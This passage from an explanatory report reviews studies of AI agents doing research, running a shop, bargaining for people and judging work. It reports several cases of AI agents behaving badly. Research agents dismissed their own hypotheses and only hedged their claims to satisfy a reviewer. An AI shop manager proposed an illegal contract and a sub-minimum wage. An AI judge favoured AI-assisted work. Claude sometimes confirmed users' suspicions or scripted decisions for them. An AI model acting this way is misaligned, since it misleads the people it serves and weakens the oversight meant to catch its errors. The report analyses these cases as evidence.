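The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents then abandoned them too quickly, after small tests on narrow data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more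 than half of their model budget unspent.

A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished PDF, had warned the agents about many of the same problems that the human reviewers raised, and it never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In the drawing experiments, too, rejecting bad versions had limited benefit while the same AI decided what to try next. The reviewing agent's verdicts are hard to interpret because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, it never saw a good paper and may reject everything.

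The human reviews also had limitations, because the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and are co-authors of the study. Some of the study's lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Ordinary conference reviewers, however, know less about the question and often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

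### A shop judged by its profits

A business can be judged more simply, by whether it makes money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claude's instructions, which were to generate profits by stocking popular products. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. People from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, filled the shelves.

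In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop at a loss. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and ignored an offer of \$100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost \$15 online. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would stop giving discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude to run such a business.

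The second phase, reported in December 2025, went much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic had simultaneously switched to newer models, rewritten the instructions, added tools, opened machines in New York and London, and put a second agent in charge as chief executive. Customers, who had enjoyed talking Claude into bad deals, were also getting tired of doing so.

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It doubts that the chief executive, another AI agent, helped. Discounts fell by about 80% after that agent started, but refunds tripled, and the agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. A company that appoints one agent to supervise another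 may have the same problem.

People stocked the shelves, but they also checked some of Claude's decisions. Claude could not pay for anything itself, so a person could check each purchase first. When the agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Another employee pointed out that the \$10 an hour Claude had offered for a security guard was below California's minimum wage. Profit figures would not have revealed either problem, and both might even have raised profits.

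Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in showing progress. But it published many embarrassing details and let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run their own test, where they found ways to get free goods.

### Sellers who couldn't see the other price

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell personal belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each of them for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Claude agents then found trading partners, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One man received a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake he would presumably have caught if he had been asked to approve the purchase.

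Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, its most advanced at the time. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got \$2.68 more as a seller and paid \$2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about \$20. A broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for \$38 when Haiku represented the seller and \$65 when Opus did.

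Participants later ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. They rated deals by both models as almost exactly fair. Anthropic writes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. Some may also have noticed the disadvantage but not cared about a few dollars.

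In an ordinary market, they would have had even less evidence of the loss. The owner of the bicycle would have seen it sell for \$38, with no sign that it could have sold for \$65. Anthropic's researchers could measure the loss only because they had sold the same things twice.

Asking for tougher bargaining made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for it got about \$6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it did not pay less. Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between models. The volunteers all worked for the company running the experiment, and the main result is convenient for that company because it charges more for its stronger models.

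### What a case without a control group can show

The five cases had different tests, and each lacks a different comparison.

| Project | Who set the direction | Test independent of the AI | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Sumner, in detail | Existing test suite | The same port by engineers working without AI |
| Nesta's analyses | Nesta set the tasks, and Claude often chose the method | Nesta's earlier work | Other analysts with the same data |
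| Research papers | The authors set the questions, and the agents chose the rest | Reviews by people who had studied the same questions | Researchers with the same time and budget |
| Shop | Anthropic set the goal, and Claude ran the business | Profit or loss | A similar shop run by a person |
| Market for belongings | Participants stated their wishes, and Claude negotiated | Prices in parallel markets | People bargaining for themselves |

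Sumner's port is good evidence that one engineer can direct agents to port half a million lines of code in under two weeks, at least with a thorough test suite and a very capable model. The research papers are evidence that agents can do all the engineering in a project and still direct it badly. We can't tell from these cases how often to expect the same results. If only successful teams write about their ports, every published account will describe a success, even if most ports fail.

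Showing that the AI's direction caused a result is harder. The research agents may have failed because they chose badly, or because six days is too short for anyone to answer such a question. Kirgis and colleagues favour the first explanation because the agents left so much of their budget unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement, but no human researchers worked under the same limits for comparison.

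The port had detailed human direction, a ready-made test and a newer model, while the research projects had AI direction and no automatic test of whether a conclusion was sound. Any of these differences could explain why the port succeeded and the research projects failed, so comparing them doesn't show whether AI direction was the cause. Project Deal assigned models at random, so it supports a causal claim about weaker and stronger agents, but not one about whether people should have let an agent bargain for them.

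Nesta's spreadsheet tests come closest to isolating the effect of human direction, because the task stayed the same while people specified more of it, and the agents went from succeeding in none of the runs to succeeding in all of them. However, the most detailed instructions also supplied the fact that the agents had missed. An analyst who knew only that the figures looked odd might not have directed the work much better than the agent did. To separate direction from knowledge, Kirgis and colleagues could rerun their projects with the same agents and budgets, randomly assigning either the agent or a researcher who has not seen the original paper to choose the next step after each failed experiment.

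## How to tell genuine improvement from apparent improvement

An apparent improvement is a gain in ratings, confidence, polish or volume without a matching gain in decision quality. It is hard to rule out in the AI-run projects because each lacked an important comparison. Experiments can also mislead if they compare AI-led work with the wrong alternative, or rely only on a measure that can rise without the work getting better.

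### Choosing the wrong baseline

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. But *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) cites the same meta-analysis for the finding that people with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of the studies. Both can be true, as in the earlier example of 100 decisions, where the AI's advice helped the person but left them slightly behind the AI.

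The right comparison depends on what an organisation is deciding. A hospital that is considering an AI for its doctors should compare doctors with and without it. If the hospital already has the AI and wants to know whether doctors should review its output, it should compare the reviewed output with the AI's unreviewed output. If it instead compared the reviewed output with the work of doctors without the AI, it would credit the reviewers with gains that came from the AI.

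The experiments in the meta-analysis predate current models, so its estimate of how much people lose by working with an AI is now mainly of historical interest. Later work, such as Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, suggests that the loss depends on how people and the AI divide the task.

A different baseline problem arises when an AI replaces a colleague. Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to create advertisements with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o. Those with the agent submitted 50% more advertisements per person, but each human pair produced about a third more in total than one person with the agent. Both people in a pair had to confirm each submission. Ju and Aral acknowledge that, because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show whether the agent made people faster or a human partner slowed them down.

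Before-and-after comparisons mislead when the work would have improved anyway. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied one-page research proposals by 35 student teams, some of which worked with AI. Each team revised its proposal after a week. Reviewers' average rating rose from 3.39 to 3.52 on a five-point scale for the AI-assisted proposals, and from 3.29 to 3.53 for the others. The difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance, so the improvement more likely came from revising the proposals than from another week with the AI.

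To expose these mistakes, researchers can give the same tasks to people alone and to the AI alone, with the same time for revision.

### Judges that favour AI-assisted work

Even with the right comparison, the judge may favour one side. Averaged over both versions, human reviewers in Chen's study rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher than the others (95% interval −0.31 to 0.40). GPT-4.1, scoring the same proposals on the same criteria, rated the AI-assisted ones 0.18 points higher. It gave an overall score of at least 4 to 94% of the AI-assisted proposals and 76% of the others. The human reviewers' average was at least 4 for 28% and 21%, respectively. GPT-4.1 and the human reviewers differed most on how broadly an idea could apply. On this criterion, GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others, and people rated them 0.16 points lower.

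A generous judge doesn't distort a comparison if it is equally generous to both sides. The problem is a difference in generosity:

apparent gain = real gain + (generosity to AI-assisted work − generosity to other work)

GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.49 points higher than the human reviewers did, and the other proposals 0.35 points higher. That difference of 0.14 accounts for most of the 0.18-point gap between its scores for the two groups. One possible cause is that models can recognise and favour their own writing, a finding Chen and colleagues cite from earlier research.

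Checking whether an AI judge's scores are close to people's, as is usual, would not have revealed this. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the human average by 0.48 points, compared with 0.57 for an individual reviewer, so a team that checked only agreement would have had good reason to trust the model.

The evidence of favouritism in this study is weak. The 0.14-point difference in generosity could be due to chance (p = 0.279), and the human reviewers' interval includes a real advantage of 0.18. AI-assisted and other teams worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have scored some questions higher than others. The statistical test also treated each team's two versions as coming from separate teams. The researchers tried four AI judges but report this comparison only for GPT-4.1.

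Other experiments, however, also suggest that AI judges favour work that AI helped to make. GPT-5 tended to rate its own side's drawings more favourably. In the advertising experiment, an AI judge rated both groups' images about equally but preferred the text and overall appeal of the advertisements made with the agent. Human raters thought those advertisements had worse images and saw no difference in overall appeal.

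A team can test its AI judge for bias by having people score a random sample from each group, without knowing which group each item came from, and then comparing how much higher the AI's scores are than theirs in each group. Checking only one group, or the average across both, would miss the bias.

### More output than anyone uses

AI can also increase the amount of work people do by more than it increases the amount that reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. It estimates that adopting successive generations of these tools, up to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on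 by 50%, and the number of finished versions they released by 30%.

The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human work. If that output grows by a factor *A* while the human work stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the constants to fit the results for autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types. These tools multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applied once, the formula predicts 54% more files changed, and the measured increase was 51%. Applied five times, it predicts 9.1% more releases, and the measured increase was 10.2%. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the formula predicts only 9.5% more releases. In this model, writing code even faster would add almost no releases unless the later stages also speed up.

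Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised, and newer tools do better than it predicts. Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by about 20%, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing code for review.

More app releases did not lead to more use. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new apps did not rise in Google's Play Store or Chrome Web Store either.

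These figures don't prove that the new apps are worse, because users have limited time and a good app may be hard to find among 100,000 others. The researchers also couldn't observe most software that companies build for their own staff, which may be useful. The estimates for individual developers could be biased because people chose when to adopt the tools and may have done so when a busy project began. But adopters and non-adopters had followed similar trends beforehand, and the same method found much smaller effects for tools without AI.

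Tracking how output is used shows whether producing more of it has helped. The employment office would count the evaluations that changed a decision, and check whether they changed it for the better, instead of counting reports.

### When ratings don't predict results

Ju and Aral checked whether advertisements that people rated highly also did well in use. In their experiment, 2,310 people completed the task of advertising a think tank's annual report, and the analysis covers 2,234 of them. Other people then rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Advertisements made with an AI agent scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 points lower for images than those made by human pairs. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind.

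The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X for 20 days. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times, or about 153 times per 100,000 views. Each extra point for text was associated with about 7 more clicks per 100,000 views, so the agent's 0.33-point advantage in text corresponded to about 2 more. Its disadvantage in images added about 4 cents to a cost per click of more than \$11. Ju and Aral conclude that the two kinds of advertisement performed about equally well overall.

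That conclusion is slightly stronger than the analysis supports. The analysis compared the two groups' results after adjusting for the ratings, so it shows no difference beyond what the ratings would predict. It could also have missed a difference of about 5% in the click rate. But any real difference was probably small compared with the visible gap in text quality.

Once the researchers accounted for the text and image ratings, the raters' stated likelihood of clicking had no detectable relationship with actual clicks, so asking people what they would do could not replace observing them. Raters look at an advertisement because they are asked to, while most users of X scroll past it.

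Putting a sample of the rated work into use shows how much a point on the rating scale is worth. Without such a test, a higher rating is hard to interpret. In the strategy experiment, for example, there is no way to convert the experts' scores into profits or avoided waste.

### When users are satisfied with bad advice

Users' approval is easy to collect, but it can't reveal a mistake that the user hasn't noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm someone's suspicions about a partner without question, or script a message that ends the relationship. According to Anthropic, where the lead researchers worked, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300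 conversations, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each type appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

In a separate sample, users had marked more than 500,000 interactions with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted values or sent messages that didn't reflect what they wanted. This drop is partly due to the method, because the signs used to identify these cases often included regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me". Approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, so a company that relied on thumbs-down ratings to find its worst advice would miss many of those cases.

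Users who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. A Claude model also did the classifying. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and some users may have approved because they wanted someone else to decide.

Companies also train models on people's preferences, so the AI could learn biases in what people approve of. The researchers tested this on 360 artificial prompts using a preference model, which predicts the responses people will like. Selecting the responses it scored highest did not much change the share that were potentially harmful.

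The risky conversations were mostly about personal matters such as relationships and health, and their rate in software development was close to zero. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about office work, although Anthropic employees also failed to notice bad deals that an agent had made for them. In Chen's study, students who worked with AI rated its helpfulness at 3.57 out of 5 afterwards, compared with an expected 3.25, but reviewers found no clear advantage in their proposals. Those averages come from at most 19 people, not all of whom gave both ratings.

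Researchers can test whether users' satisfaction depends on quality by planting mistakes in the AI's work and checking whether approval falls. They can also ask users how satisfied they are again once the consequences are known.

### A test that could establish genuine improvement

A convincing test of the employment office's arrangement would compare four ways of evaluating a programme, with chance deciding which evaluations go to which. An analyst could work alone, the agent could work alone, the agent could lead while an analyst edits, or an analyst could lead while the agent carries out the work. Suppose these produce sound conclusions in 60, 80, 76 and 84 cases out of 100. Then

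effect of adding an AI that leads = 76 − 60 = +16

effect of the analyst's editing = 76 − 80 = −4

effect of letting the analyst lead instead = 84 − 76 = +8

An office that compared only its old way of working with its new one would report the gain of 16. It would miss that its editors were making the agent's work worse and would be more useful setting the direction.

Judges should not know who led each evaluation. Removing names may not be enough, because in about two thirds of cases the best AI classifiers in Chen's study correctly identified from the research question and method whether a team had worked with AI. Researchers could ask judges to guess who led each evaluation after scoring it, then check whether the guesses are related to the scores.

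The agent should be known to be wrong in some of the evaluations. For example, researchers could construct records for a programme whose true effect is 3 points but where a simple before-and-after comparison gives 20. They would need to report these cases separately, because how often the AI is wrong can determine whether it helps, as the reasoning problems showed. If half of the cases had planted errors, combining them with the other results would make a mostly reliable agent look worse than it is.

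Later outcomes would show whether the city made better decisions. Researchers could compare the next applicants who got a place in an expanded programme with those who didn't, but they would have nothing to measure for programmes that the office closed. The office could solve this by deciding the fate of some borderline programmes at random, if its director and the public would accept that.

Finally, at the end of the trial, every analyst should evaluate a programme without the agent's help, to show whether those who had been editing its work have lost any skill.

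Several experiments meet some of these conditions:

| Experiment | Does chance decide who leads? | Solo baselines | How the work is judged | Is the AI known to be wrong in some cases? | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (Hosanagar and Ahn) | Yes | Person | Raters who don't know the source | No | No |
| Short advertisements (Zhang and Gosline) | No | Person and AI | Raters who don't know the source | No | No |
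| Fact-checking (Agarwal and colleagues) | Partly | Person and AI | Known answers | Yes | No |
| Reasoning problems (Shaw and Nave) | No | Person; researchers set the AI's accuracy | Known answers | Yes | No |
| Kenyan businesses (Otis and colleagues) | No | Person with a standard guide | Revenue and profit | No | Yes |
| Advertisements by teams (Ju and Aral) | No | None | Raters, then clicks | No | Yes |

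The study by Agarwal and colleagues is marked only "partly" in the second column because it varied who made each decision, but the task involved no plan or method to set. None of the six experiments was designed to show whether people had lost skill once the AI was gone. The 2005 air-traffic simulation, in which controllers lost their warning device, came closer, but it tested a sudden failure after a short period of use, not how someone's skills change over a year.

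The table omits Chen's study, which compared teams that mostly answered different questions, and the estimates for GitHub developers, which come from observing people who had chosen their own tools. Both are better suited to raising doubts about a claimed improvement than to establishing one.

### Can speed and breadth be real gains?

Producing work of the same quality in less time is also a real gain. If people with an agent make 50% more advertisements and each performs as well as before, an advertisement takes a third less of their time. The same applies to the radiologists who reported on scans 24% faster with AI drafts, provided that their accuracy did not fall.

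That proviso needs its own evidence, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two things are equal. One way to get it is to decide in advance how much quality one would give up for the extra speed, and then check that the data rule out a larger loss. A department willing to lose 0.2 points on Chen's five-point scale could not rely on that study, because its interval includes a loss of 0.31 points for AI-assisted proposals.

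Producing a wider range of work can also be a real improvement, but counting the outputs tends to overstate that range. Advertisements made with the agent were worded more alike, so 50% more of them probably meant less than 50% more variety. This matters little if the department wants many versions of a message that already works, but it matters more if the department is looking for a new message.

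For decisions, the value of doing more also depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose 80% of the employment office's evaluations are sound. If a sound evaluation benefits the city by *v* and a misleading one harms it by *c*, an extra evaluation is worth 0.8*v* − 0.2*c* on average. Doing more therefore helps the city only if the harm from a misleading evaluation is less than four times the benefit of a sound one. If only 60% are sound, the harm must be less than one and a half times the benefit.

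Nobody would otherwise have done some of the extra work, such as Sumner's port. Compared with no work at all, AI-led work looks useful even when it is mediocre, but an evaluation can be worse than none. The agent quickly gave the employment office a polished but misleading case for raising the training course's budget, which the office might otherwise have left alone.
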